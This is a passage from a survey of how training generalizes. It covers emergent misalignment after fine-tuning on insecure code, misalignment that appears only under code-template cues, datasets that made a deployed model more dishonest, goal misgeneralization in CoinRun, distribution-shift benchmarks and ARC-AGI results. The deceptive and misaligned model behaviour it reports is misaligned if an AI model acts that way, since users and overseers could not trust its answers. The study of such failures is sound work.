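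Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, at first found an even faster reversal. About 40 examples of safe financial advice corrected a model trained on risky advice, and the model then resisted a second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Rao and colleagues report that when they shortened the safe answers to match, the apparent rapid reversal largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. They used a different model and data from Wang and colleagues, so this doesn't refute the earlier result, but it shows why such tests need answers of equal length.

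A model can also pass the usual test questions and still have the misaligned behaviour. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They tested the models on the same questions twice, the second time with an instruction to fill in a code template and return the answer as a Python string.

| Model | Insecure code in the training mixture | Misaligned answers, ordinary questions | Misaligned answers, code template |
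|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

The conversations had apparently taught the models to behave well only in some contexts. Similarly, when models were fine-tuned on conversations after the insecure code, cues related to code still brought out misaligned answers after 10,000 benign examples. Even GPT-4.1 trained on the control dataset of educational requests gave misaligned answers when the test prompts resembled the training prompts.

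### Replications in newer models

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o and then tested 12 open models with 4 billion to 671 billion parameters. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code by having both complete 240 unfinished sentences. Only two models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became significantly more misaligned in both training runs. Three others did so in one of the two runs. Larger models were more susceptible.

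Domingues and colleagues found no clear relation between a model's size and how much its behaviour worsened after fine-tuning. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and dangerous advice, on subjects outside the training data. Their score is the share of the possible deterioration that occurred, so 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result. Scores ranged from 0.57 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Gemma-4-31B, another recent model, scored 0.08.

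Newer models may still be vulnerable. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, and they suggest that LoRA may have had little influence on Qwen3.8-27B because it left an important part of that model's architecture unchanged. Ministral-3-14B's high score is also uncertain, since the model lost almost seven percentage points on tests of general ability. Gemma's average score was low, but it scored 0.43 for deception. Across these models, insecure code had no measurable effect on average on the eight questions from the original study, but it raised their score for discrimination by 0.18, a change that testing with only those eight questions would have missed.

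### Harmless-looking data

Insecure code contains something wrong, but datasets in which no single example looks harmful can also have side effects. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which training on outdated bird names led a model to answer as if it lived in the 19th century. The inference is reasonable, since people who used those names did live then, but it goes far beyond birds. The paper also cites Anthropic's finding that a dataset for teaching business skills had made Claude Opus 4.7, a deployed model, more dishonest.

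Ye and colleagues used an automated search to collect 6,575 datasets with such effects, covering eight behaviours. Each dataset contains about 150 pairs of prompts and responses. Machine-learning researchers read samples from 64 datasets and, in 63% of trials, correctly identified a behaviour that the data would induce, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model was right 86% of the time.

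The collection shows that unexpected side effects can take many forms, but not that they are common, because the datasets were found by searching for such effects. Some may also be small, since a dataset qualified if the behaviour became more frequent than random variation in the original model could readily explain. The prediction results are more troubling for anyone who relies on reading training data to judge what a model will learn.

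### The right skill and the wrong goal

In all these cases, training changed behaviour that the examples did not cover. A learner can also perform perfectly in training yet learn something other than the intended task. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end.

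The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but it usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that the agent's abilities carry over to a new environment but its behaviour there fits a different reward from the one it was trained on. "Goal" here refers only to the reward that its behaviour fits, not to anything the agent understands.

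The agent was rewarded for reaching the coin, but in every training level, reaching the coin also meant reaching the end of the level, so the training data could not distinguish the two goals. More levels of this kind would have provided no evidence for one goal over the other, however much their obstacles varied. The goal the agent learned therefore depended on which was easier to learn with its network and training algorithm, and running to the right was apparently easier than recognizing a coin. Misleading correlations in image data cause a similar problem for classifiers.

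In another test, Langosco and colleagues made the wall at the end of the level permeable. In all 114 cases in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, so it had learned a different substitute for the coin than the part that chooses actions.

The raw score can hide such a failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later study named after the game, an agent trained the same way reached the moved coin in 59.13% of levels. A baseline agent reached it in 55.50%, so most of these successes probably happened because the coin lay on the agent's route.

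When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, so that those levels rewarded the two goals differently, the agent went for the coin much more often in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over only the last 20% of each level could then find them anywhere.

This remedy worked less well in a maze, where an agent had to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner during training. When the researchers varied the cheese's position within a region around that corner, the agent kept relying on the location until the region was quite large. The 2% is also a share of a long training run, so the result doesn't show that a finished agent could correct its goal from a few additional examples.

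### Stating what should carry over

Research funders have made reliable generalization of good behaviour a goal in its own right. Schmidt Sciences writes in its 2026 research agenda, *The Science of Trustworthy AI*, that if behaviour "reliably and predictably generalizes to novel contexts", society could safely use increasingly capable AI for science and other broad benefits.

The agenda does not define a test that would establish this, but it invites proposals on several open research questions. One is how to design evaluations that measure the property they claim to measure, predict behaviour in real use, and remain informative when developers optimize for them. Others are what evidence would distinguish a real change in a system's goals from better performance under training conditions, and what would falsify a claim that an evaluation is reliable enough for decisions about deployment.

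Developers can already meet one requirement, which is to state before training what should generalize and what should not, and then to test both. For the game, they might state that the agent should reach the coin wherever it lies, and they would then need to test it on levels with the coin in other places. For a model fine-tuned to write shorter code, they might want shorter code in other programming languages too, but no change in how the model answers medical questions or warns about dangerous commands.

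Developers can't list every behaviour that should stay the same, because people are poor at predicting side effects from the training data. So developers need a broad set of standard tests as well as their own predictions. They should compare the model with a copy trained on harmless answers to the same prompts, and ask the test questions both with and without cues from the training data.

Researchers can then plot intended and unintended changes as two curves against the number of examples. Schreiber and Goldstein did something close to this by testing models at intervals during training on insecure code. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task after eight updates, or about 1,000 examples, and was not significantly more misaligned than the copy trained on secure code. The misalignment appeared only during the remaining 4,000 or so examples, and a curve for the coding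 task alone would have given no reason to stop before then.

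## Tests on naturally occurring shifts

Langosco and colleagues produced their shift deliberately, by moving a coin. Most of the shifts that trouble users happen without an experimenter, such as when a hospital changes its tissue stain or a conservation project sets up cameras in a new forest. Researchers have built benchmarks from records of such changes to test learners, but these benchmarks give the experimenter less control over what differs between training and testing.

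### A hospital left out of training

*WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) is a collection of ten datasets in which the shift comes from a change of hospital, camera, country, year, customer or software project. Each example is labeled with its source, and a learning algorithm can use that label during training.

One of the ten, Camelyon17-WILDS, is a real version of the tumour classification problem. It contains 455,954 images, each 96 pixels square, taken from five hospitals' lymph node slides. The patients had breast cancer that might have spread, and the classifier has to detect whether each image shows tumour tissue. Half the images in each test set do, so guessing would score 50%. Earlier work suggests that staining is the main difference between the hospitals' slides.

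Koh and colleagues first used ordinary training, which minimizes the average error over all the training images. The classifier was right on 93.2% of new images from the training hospitals, but on only 70.3% of images from a hospital left out of training, so it lost more than half of its advantage over guessing. Accuracy at the unseen hospital also varied between training runs, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points.

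The drop of 22.9 points may not be entirely due to the shift, because the unseen hospital's slides could be harder to classify. A better comparison tests two models on the same images, when only one of the models has trained on data from that source. Koh and colleagues did this with RxRx1, a dataset of cell photographs where the task is to identify which of 1,139 genetic treatments the cells received. Accuracy was 35.9% on new images from the training batches and 29.9% on images from unfamiliar batches, a difference of 6 points. When they replaced part of the training set with about 17,000 images from the unfamiliar batches, roughly one per treatment from each batch, accuracy on the remaining images from those batches rose to 39.8%. The shift had therefore lowered accuracy by about 10 points.

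In another case, models that predicted whether people stopped by the New York police were carrying weapons did much worse for some racial groups and locations than for others. The better comparison ruled out a shift as the cause, because training specifically on the groups with the worst results did not help. Koh and colleagues concluded that the data for those groups were noisier.

WILDS excludes that dataset, along with others in which the shift did little harm to performance, including several that tested changes of product category or year in online reviews. WILDS can't show how often real shifts cause serious failures, because its creators selected shifts that do.

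### Invariant risk minimization

WILDS usually supplies training data from several sources, which methods based on invariance need. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) proposed a well-known method of this kind, known as IRM, and illustrates it with pictures of cows and camels. If 80% of the cows in one country's pictures stand on green pasture and 90% do in another's, the link between cows and grass varies, so the model should rely on the cow's shape instead.

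IRM divides a model into two parts. The representation Φ turns an input into features, and the classifier *w* turns the features into a prediction. If R_e is the average loss in environment *e*, the objective is to

minimize Σ_e R_e(w∘Φ), subject to *w* being the best classifier on top of Φ in every training environment

If Φ includes grass, the best weight for grass differs between the two countries, so no single *w* can satisfy the condition. This problem is hard to solve directly, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced the condition with a penalty:

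minimize Σ_e [R_e(Φ) + λ · (dR_e(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²]

Φ is the entire predictor, and *w* is a single number that multiplies its output. The derivative is zero when scaling all the predictions slightly up or down would not reduce the error in that environment. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty.

One of their examples has two features. The stable feature *x*₁ helps to cause the quantity *y*, while the misleading feature *x*₂ is a consequence of it:

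*x*₁ = noise with variance σ²
*y* = *x*₁ + noise with variance σ²
*x*₂ = *y* + noise with variance 1

The two training environments have σ² = 10 and σ² = 20. In both, *x*₂ is an almost perfect copy of *y*, so ordinary training gives it most of the weight, producing the rule 0.0625*x*₁ + 0.9375*x*₂. The table compares this rule with using *x*₁ itself as the prediction. In the last column, a fault has fixed *x*₂ at 100.

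| Rule | Squared error, σ² = 10 | Squared error, σ² = 20 | Squared error, σ² = 10 and *x*₂ fixed at 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.92 | 0.96 | about 8,800 |
| Stable feature only | 10 | 20 | 10 |

The training errors give no reason to reject the first rule, but IRM penalizes it because its error would fall in the first environment if all its predictions were 1.5% smaller, and in the second if they were 0.8% larger. The penalty is about 0.34 in each environment. The stable rule has no penalty, but its errors add up to 30, compared with 1.9 for the first rule. IRM therefore selects the stable rule over the first only if λ is above about 41. In practice λ may have to be much larger, and Arjovsky and colleagues used about 91,000 in one experiment.

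### Too few environments

With only one training environment, IRM would fail in this example, because the rule that best fits that environment has zero penalty there even though it relies on the misleading feature. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved a general version of this result for classification in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020).

In their model, some features have the same relation to the label in every environment, and *d* other features have a relation that changes with the environment. If the observed data are a linear function of these features, and the learner has unlimited data from E environments, the best solution to IRM's objective ignores the *d* changeable features only if E is greater than *d*.

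The proof constructs a combination of misleading features that looks stable. Suppose the misleading features are tint and brightness, each with a variance of 1. In tumour images their averages are 2 and 1 at hospital A, and 1 and 2 at hospital B. In healthy tissue these averages are negated. Neither feature alone has the same relation to tumours at both hospitals, but their sum does, because it averages 3 for tumours and −3 for healthy tissue at each. The best weight for the sum is therefore the same at both hospitals, which satisfies IRM's condition. Because the sum also carries information about the label, adding it to the stable features reduces errors at these hospitals, so IRM selects a classifier that uses it. If tint and brightness average −2 and −1 for tumours at a new hospital, the sum wrongly indicates healthy tissue.

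A third training hospital could expose the problem. If both averages were 1 there, the sum would average 2 and need a different weight, and no other combination of tint and brightness would satisfy the condition at all three hospitals. In general, a combination of *d* misleading features has *d* weights to choose, and each environment adds one equation. Some combination satisfies all the equations as long as there are no more than *d* environments. Images may have a great many misleading features, while Camelyon17-WILDS has five hospitals in total.

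When the data depend non-linearly on the features, adding environments may not solve the problem. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a classifier that ignores the misleading features on nearly all the training data but uses them in any environment sufficiently far from the training ones. Its IRM penalty is so small that detecting the penalty could take an exponentially large sample. If the misleading features reverse their relation to the label, the classifier can be wrong more than 97% of the time. The theorem shows that such a classifier exists and scores well under IRM's objective, but it does not show that training would find it.

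Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) found in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* that the practical, penalty-based version of invariant risk minimization (IRM) can miss stable relations even in very simple problems and then do worse than ordinary training. They also found that IRM is very sensitive to which examples are in the sample.

### Comparisons with ordinary training

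Koh and colleagues tested IRM, CORAL and group DRO on WILDS. CORAL penalizes differences between environments in the averages and correlations of a network's internal features. Group DRO trains on whichever environment currently has the highest loss. Each row of the table uses its dataset's own measure, and higher is better.

| Dataset and change | Ordinary training, no shift | Ordinary training | CORAL | IRM | Group DRO |
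|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, new hospital | 93.2 | 70.3 | 59.5 | 64.2 | 68.4 |
| iWildCam, new cameras | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 | 15.1 | 23.9 |
| RxRx1, new batches | 39.8 | 29.9 | 28.4 | 8.2 | 23.0 |
| Py150, new software projects | 75.4 | 67.9 | 65.9 | 64.3 | 65.9 |
| CivilComments, worst-served group | 92.2 | 56.0 | 65.6 | 66.3 | 70.0 |

The specialized methods clearly helped only on CivilComments, where a model has to recognize abusive comments and is scored on its accuracy for the demographic group where it does worst. That group was already in the training data, so giving it more weight was enough to help. Koh and colleagues say CORAL and IRM helped there because their versions of both methods showed the model more examples from small groups.

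On RxRx1, IRM's accuracy was also low on familiar batches, at 9.9%. Because it had learned so little, its accuracy fell by only 1.7 points from familiar to unfamiliar batches, compared with 6 for ordinary training. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) proposes that a similar problem explains why methods with penalties disappoint in general. They raise the training error, which can reduce accuracy on unfamiliar data by more than the smaller drop improves it. Its remedy is to reduce the penalty only among solutions that already fit the training data as well as possible.

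*Wild-Time* (2022) tests shifts over time on six tasks in areas such as news, healthcare and face recognition. Performance dropped substantially on later data in all six. The paper compares 13 approaches, including invariant learning, ensembles and continual learning, and none was consistently more robust than ordinary training.

The most systematic comparison was *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), which introduced DomainBed, a test program with seven image datasets and nine training methods, including ordinary training. For each method and each held-out environment, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tried 20 random combinations of settings. They repeated the whole study three times, training 45,900 networks in total.

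Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy. The best specialized method, CORAL, averaged 67.2%, while a method based on MAML averaged 66.8% and IRM averaged 66.0%. Ordinary training also beat the best published results on four standard datasets. On PACS, which consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7%, compared with 84.5% for the best published result. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute this to their larger network, more varied alterations of the training images and careful tuning. The specialized methods had looked better partly because earlier studies compared them with weak baselines.

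The comparison also showed that test data can help a method without readers noticing. *Fishr* (2021) describes Colored MNIST as a task of classifying handwritten digits as low (0–4) or high (5–9), with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Green digits are labelled high 90% and 80% of the time in the two training environments, but only 10% of the time in the test environment. A model that uses only shape would be right 75% of the time in every environment. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz averaged scores over the choice of held-out environment. When they chose the settings using data from the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% and ordinary training 52.0%. When they used labelled data from the test environment instead, IRM scored 70.2% and ordinary training 58.5%. IRM's advantage on this dataset therefore depended on additional examples, even though it was not trained on them. Gulrajani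 and Lopez-Paz note that some earlier papers did not report how they had chosen their settings.

Slavutsky and Blei (2026), in *Robust Representation Learning through Explicit Environment Modeling*, report better results than invariant methods. This does not overturn DomainBed's finding, because the baseline to beat in DomainBed is well-tuned ordinary training. They address a case that invariant methods exclude, in which hospitals use different criteria for diagnosing pneumonia, so no feature of an X-ray has a fixed relation to the diagnosis. In their main model, each hospital adds its own constant to a score computed from the image. The model learns from the training hospitals how widely the constants vary, then averages over the possible values at a new hospital. For yes-or-no diagnoses, this gives the same answers as setting the constant to zero. A few labelled X-rays from the new hospital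 could improve on that, because the model would only have to estimate one number from them.

### What examples from the new environment add

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz question whether some of their own datasets are realistic. They point out that anyone who wanted to classify cartoons would simply collect a small labelled set of cartoons. Whoever does this must then decide which parts of a model to change with so few examples.

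*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) proposes retraining only the last layer, which combines the network's features into an answer. This is done with a small set of images in which the misleading feature no longer predicts the label. In a network with 2,048 features, a common number, a last layer that gives a yes-or-no answer has 2,049 weights, compared with millions in the whole network. As in the case Du and colleagues analysed, a few examples can be enough to fit the new weights, but they can't supply a feature the network hasn't learned.

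Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, compared fine-tuning different groups of layers on seven real-world tasks. Tuning a well-chosen group matched or beat the usual approaches, but the best group depended on the type of shift. For corrupted images, the first few layers worked best, not the last. A plausible reason is that the first layers process the raw image, so correcting them can give the later layers features like those they were trained on. A new tissue stain might also be best handled by tuning the early layers, while a new definition of a tumour would more naturally require changes near the output. Lee and colleagues suggest that tuning more of the network on a small dataset can erase useful knowledge from pretraining.

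Some methods need no labels from the new environment. *Adaptive Risk Minimization* (Zhang, Marklund and colleagues, 2020) introduced a method of the same name that trains a model to adapt using unlabelled data. Each training step draws a batch from one source, such as one person's handwriting, and the model adapts to it without the labels. Training then uses the labels to improve how well the model performs after adapting. At test time, the model adapts in the same way to a batch from a new source.

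In a post for the Stanford AI Lab, the researchers give the example of a handwritten character that could be a "2" with a loop or an "a". If the same person has written other 2s without loops, it is probably an "a", and the model can use this information without labels for any of the characters. Across several image-classification tests, the method improved on earlier methods by 1 to 4 percentage points. The simplest version, which adjusts how the network normalizes its internal activity, often did best.

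Unlabelled images can reveal a new stain or handwriting style but, as Ben-David and colleagues' bound implies, not a changed labelling convention.

Labelled examples can help much more, but their effect is easy to overestimate. Before RxRx1 became part of WILDS, the competition site Kaggle held a contest on it in which the best entries identified the treatments in new batches almost perfectly. Contestants had labels for the control samples in each new batch, 31 on each of four plates, or *k* = 124 per batch. The top teams used these to generate provisional labels for the other samples. They also had more detailed images, combined two images of each sample, and relied on each treatment normally appearing only once per batch. Koh and colleagues say that this last technique doesn't amount to better generalization. The contest therefore doesn't show how much of the difference between near-perfect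 accuracy and the 29.9% in WILDS came from the 124 labels.

### Pretraining on the web

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that standard ways of improving accuracy on familiar images also worked well on unfamiliar ones. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied this pattern across many models and several kinds of shift, and found that accuracy before the shift closely predicted accuracy after it. Most models lay near a single line when the two accuracies were plotted against each other, so a model that did better on the new data usually did so because it was better in general. The relation was much weaker on Camelyon17-WILDS, a dataset of tumour images from several hospitals, so a hospital can't rely on accuracy before the shift when choosing a tumour classifier.

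Some models pretrained on web data scored well above the line. OpenAI's CLIP learned to match 400 million images with the text that accompanied them online. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) compared CLIP with a network trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Both correctly classified 76.2% of ImageNet's test images. On paintings, cartoons and other renditions of the same kinds of object, CLIP scored 88.9% and the other network 37.7%.

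CLIP differed from the ImageNet network in several ways, including its training method, its use of language, and the amount and variety of its data. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) varied these separately in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training*, and concluded that the variety of the training images explained most of the robustness. Paintings and cartoons were a new domain for the ImageNet network but probably not for CLIP, because its training images came from the web, which contains many of them.

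Two later studies removed such images and retrained the model. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) removed web images that were too similar to the test images, so that the remaining data were no closer to the tests than ImageNet is. Performance fell on some tests but remained high overall, so near copies of the test images probably do not explain most of CLIP's success. But such a filter can remove the drawings of dogs most similar to the test images and still leave many other drawings in the data.

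Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*) separated natural photographs from renditions and trained models on the photographs alone. These models did much worse on renditions. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalize from photographs to drawings therefore came from having trained on drawings.

This hardly matters to someone who wants to classify drawings, because CLIP does that well enough. Natural-shift benchmarks are good evidence that a model will handle the changes they contain, wherever that ability came from. They can't show that it would handle a kind of image it has never encountered unless its developers disclose what it was trained on. Otherwise, outsiders would need to test it on images that could not have been in the training set, such as slides prepared with a stain that laboratories introduced after the model was trained.

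## The ARC-AGI tests of learning new tasks

Researchers can test a model on tasks it can't have seen in training by inventing the tasks and keeping them secret. François Chollet did this in 2019 with ARC, the coloured-grid puzzles that researchers later used to test DreamCoder and test-time training. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded with the entrepreneur Mike Knoop, now runs three versions, ARC-AGI-1, 2 and 3. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which the foundation defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person can.

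### Chollet's formula

Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a learner turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it has not met before. For one task and one set of training examples, the core of his formula is

efficiency = GD / (P + E)

Let S be the shortest program that performs the task to a required standard. The generalization difficulty, GD, is the share of S, measured in bits, that is missing from the shortest program that fits the training examples. P is the share of S that the learner has before training. E is the relevant new information that the learner receives during training, also as a share of S. The full formula averages this ratio over possible sets of training examples and over a range of tasks, with more weight on more valuable tasks.

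Suppose S is 100 bits long and the best program for the training examples leaves 40 of them to find, so GD is 0.4. Learner A starts with 20 of the bits and takes in 80 more, so its efficiency is 0.4/1.0 = 0.40. Learner B starts with 60 bits but needs examples worth another 90 because it keeps forgetting what it has seen, so its efficiency is 0.4/1.5, or about 0.27. Both learners end up equally skilled, but B gets less credit because it started with more and used more. If the best program for the training examples already solves the test cases, GD is zero and learners get no credit for the task.

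Nobody can compute these quantities exactly. A researcher can find a short program for a task, but no general method can prove that a shorter one doesn't exist. For a language model, P is also hard to compute, because one would have to work out how much of each solution its billions of weights already contain. Developers rarely disclose the prior data that would help. Researchers also have no agreed list of tasks to average over.

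ARC is therefore designed to control the terms of the formula instead of calculating them. Each puzzle comes with only a few examples, which limits E. The test puzzles are new and secret. They also require only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, such as the idea that objects persist or that some things pursue goals, so that P is about the same for every test-taker. This control on P works reasonably well for people, but not for a model that has trained on a million similar puzzles.

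Some critics object to the definition itself. One speaker in the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) agrees that acquiring skills efficiently is a manifestation of intelligence, but doubts that this is all people ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more practical worry that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

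### From grids to games

A puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 consists of a few pairs of input and output grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells in ten possible colours, and a test input whose output the solver must draw. In an invented example, the first pair's input shows two blue rectangles on a black background, and in the output the larger one, on the left, has turned red. The rule could be "make the largest one red" or "make the leftmost one red". In the second pair, the red rectangle is on the right, which rules out "leftmost". In the third, a tall rectangle of six cells stays blue and a squat one of eight turns red, which rules out "tallest". The test input contains five rectangles, and an answer counts only if every cell is right.

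ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, keeps this format, but its puzzles take more steps to solve. A solver may have to apply several rules in sequence, or work out that a shape in one part of the grid is a symbol for what to do in another. The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take about 30 seconds on average for a puzzle from the first set and about 300 seconds for one from the second.

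ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing moves until the player acts. The player knows from the instructions only that this is a game and that the goal is to win, and has to work out the controls, the rules and what counts as winning. The first level is easy, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. Each action returns a new picture of the game, so the additional examples come from the player's own actions.

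The designers also had a practical test of novelty, which resembles the description-length idea. If one program could solve two of the games and was at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

The foundation scores each level by dividing the human baseline number of actions by the agent's number and squaring the result. If the baseline is 10 actions, an agent that needs 20 scores (10/20)² = 25%, and one that needs 100 scores 1%. In a five-level game, the levels have weights from 1 to 5, so an agent that finishes only the first three, matching the human baseline on each, scores 6/15, or 40%. If it takes twice as many actions on those three levels, it scores 10%. Because the score depends on the number of actions as well as the levels finished, an agent that finishes every level of every game with twice the baseline number of actions scores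 25%.

The third test therefore comes closest of the three to measuring sample efficiency, though it still doesn't count prior data or reasoning between actions.

### The human baseline

More than 400 untrained people tried the puzzles for ARC-AGI-2. For the third test, 486 members of the public played 414 candidate games in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco. They received $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for each game they solved. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the test only if at least two of them completed every level without having seen the game before.

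The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that at least one of the ten testers solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would score 48% on the 25 public games.

The baseline for a level is roughly the median number of actions, counting only the people who finished it. At launch the baseline was stricter. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes it as the second-best result among the ten players, with no bonus for beating it. The current rule gives some extra credit for using fewer actions than the baseline.

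### Program search

The winner of the first ARC competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by brute-force program search, an approach that dominated for three years. Like DreamCoder, it combined operations that people had written for such puzzles, but it tried one combination after another until one fitted all the examples. With 100 operations there are 100 million programs of four steps and ten billion of five, so the method fails when a puzzle needs a long program. It also fails when a puzzle needs an operation that nobody had written.

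Later systems had a language model write the candidate programs. In SOAR, which won second place in the foundation's 2025 paper awards, the model writes programs, revises the ones that fail, and then trains on the record of its own search. ARC Prize reports that SOAR scored up to 52% on ARC-AGI-1. SOAR's library is in effect everything the model knows about programming, so it is far more flexible, but its prior knowledge is impossible to list.

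*Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (Rudakov, Shock and Cowley, 2025) describes a related method that did surprisingly well in a preview of ARC-AGI-3 in the summer of 2025. The agent keeps a map of the screens it has visited and the actions it has tried from each, and explores what is left, without learning anything. It solved a median of 30 of the 52 preview levels, far more than the leading language models of the time, so the number of levels solved was poor evidence of learning. The designers of the final version rejected levels that random play would solve more than once in 10,000 attempts, and the squared score gives little credit for exhaustive exploration.

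### Long reasoning and many attempts

Language models that answered immediately did badly on ARC-AGI-1 for years, even as they grew larger. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, which writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, did much better. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*, it scored 75.7% within the foundation's cost limit by generating six solutions per puzzle, and 87.5% by generating 1,024, which took 172 times as much computation.

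OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on the public training puzzles, so it had practised the format. The extra computation accounts for about 12 points of the higher score. More computation can't account for most of the progress since then, because costs have fallen. Alberto, in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, notes that GPT-5.6 scored above 90% on both grid tests in 2026 at a negligible cost per puzzle. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that costs differed more than a thousandfold between systems with similar accuracy.

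### Very small networks

Some researchers trained tiny networks only on puzzles, without using a language model. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (2025) has 27 million parameters in two connected modules, one that updates slowly and another that updates quickly. It revises its answer over several rounds. When ARC Prize tested it on hidden puzzles, it scored 32% on ARC-AGI-1 and 2% on ARC-AGI-2.

The foundation then ran ablations, experiments that remove or replace one part of a system at a time. Replacing the two modules with an ordinary transformer of similar size lowered the score by only about five points. The rounds of revision mattered much more, especially during training. In another run, the researchers left out the other training puzzles and trained the network only on the example pairs of the puzzles it would be tested on. It still scored 31% on the public evaluation set, compared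 with 41% for the full version. Most of its ability therefore came from training on the test puzzles' own examples, much as in test-time training, and rather little came from other puzzles.

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model simplified this design to one network of about 7 million parameters and did better. ARC Prize lists its scores as 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, and gave it first place in the 2025 paper awards. Her ablations used Sudoku instead of ARC. The unmodified model solved 87% of the test puzzles. Doubling the layers while halving the inner steps reduced this to about 80%. Training only on the last step of each round of revision, instead of the whole round, reduced it to about 57%.

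CompressARC has 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. For each puzzle, it starts from random weights and trains on that puzzle alone, searching for the shortest description of the example pairs and the test input. It then derives the answer from that description. It scored about 20% on ARC-AGI-1 and 4% on ARC-AGI-2. Contamination can't explain these scores, because the model wasn't trained on any data before each puzzle. However, its designers built in some knowledge of ARC, including the assumption about swapped colours that Akyürek and colleagues used in test-time training.

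All these scores are far below those of the leading language models, but they come from systems with known training data.

### The scores so far

On ARC-AGI-2, the best score rose from 3.0% in May 2025 to 92.5% in July 2026. Entrants in the foundation's own competition, who have a small computing budget, scored lower. According to ARC Prize, the 2025 winner reached 24% at a cost of $0.20 per puzzle. That team, from NVIDIA, used a model with 4 billion parameters, artificial puzzles and test-time training.

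Scores on ARC-AGI-3 started much lower. The best result at launch was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, and the April revision of the foundation's paper gives 0.50% for Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the record to 7.8%. In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the new model scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with another. These figures are for the 55 "semi-private" games, which companies' models are given only during testing.

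OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November 2026, but the launch benchmarks that Zvi Mowshowitz lists in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* don't include ARC-AGI. ARC Prize said it planned to announce the results of its 2026 competition on 4 December.

### The dispute over the harness

The foundation originally wanted a harness that gave models as little help as possible. This was reasonable, because people can give a harness strategies that suit only some games. That evidently happened with a harness that researchers at Duke University developed on a few public games. It raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% in one game but left it at 0% in another.

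OpenAI objected in July 2026 that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only a record of the moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part. As a result, GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at every turn. OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the reasoning, and the other, called compaction, summarizes old material instead of deleting it. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much.

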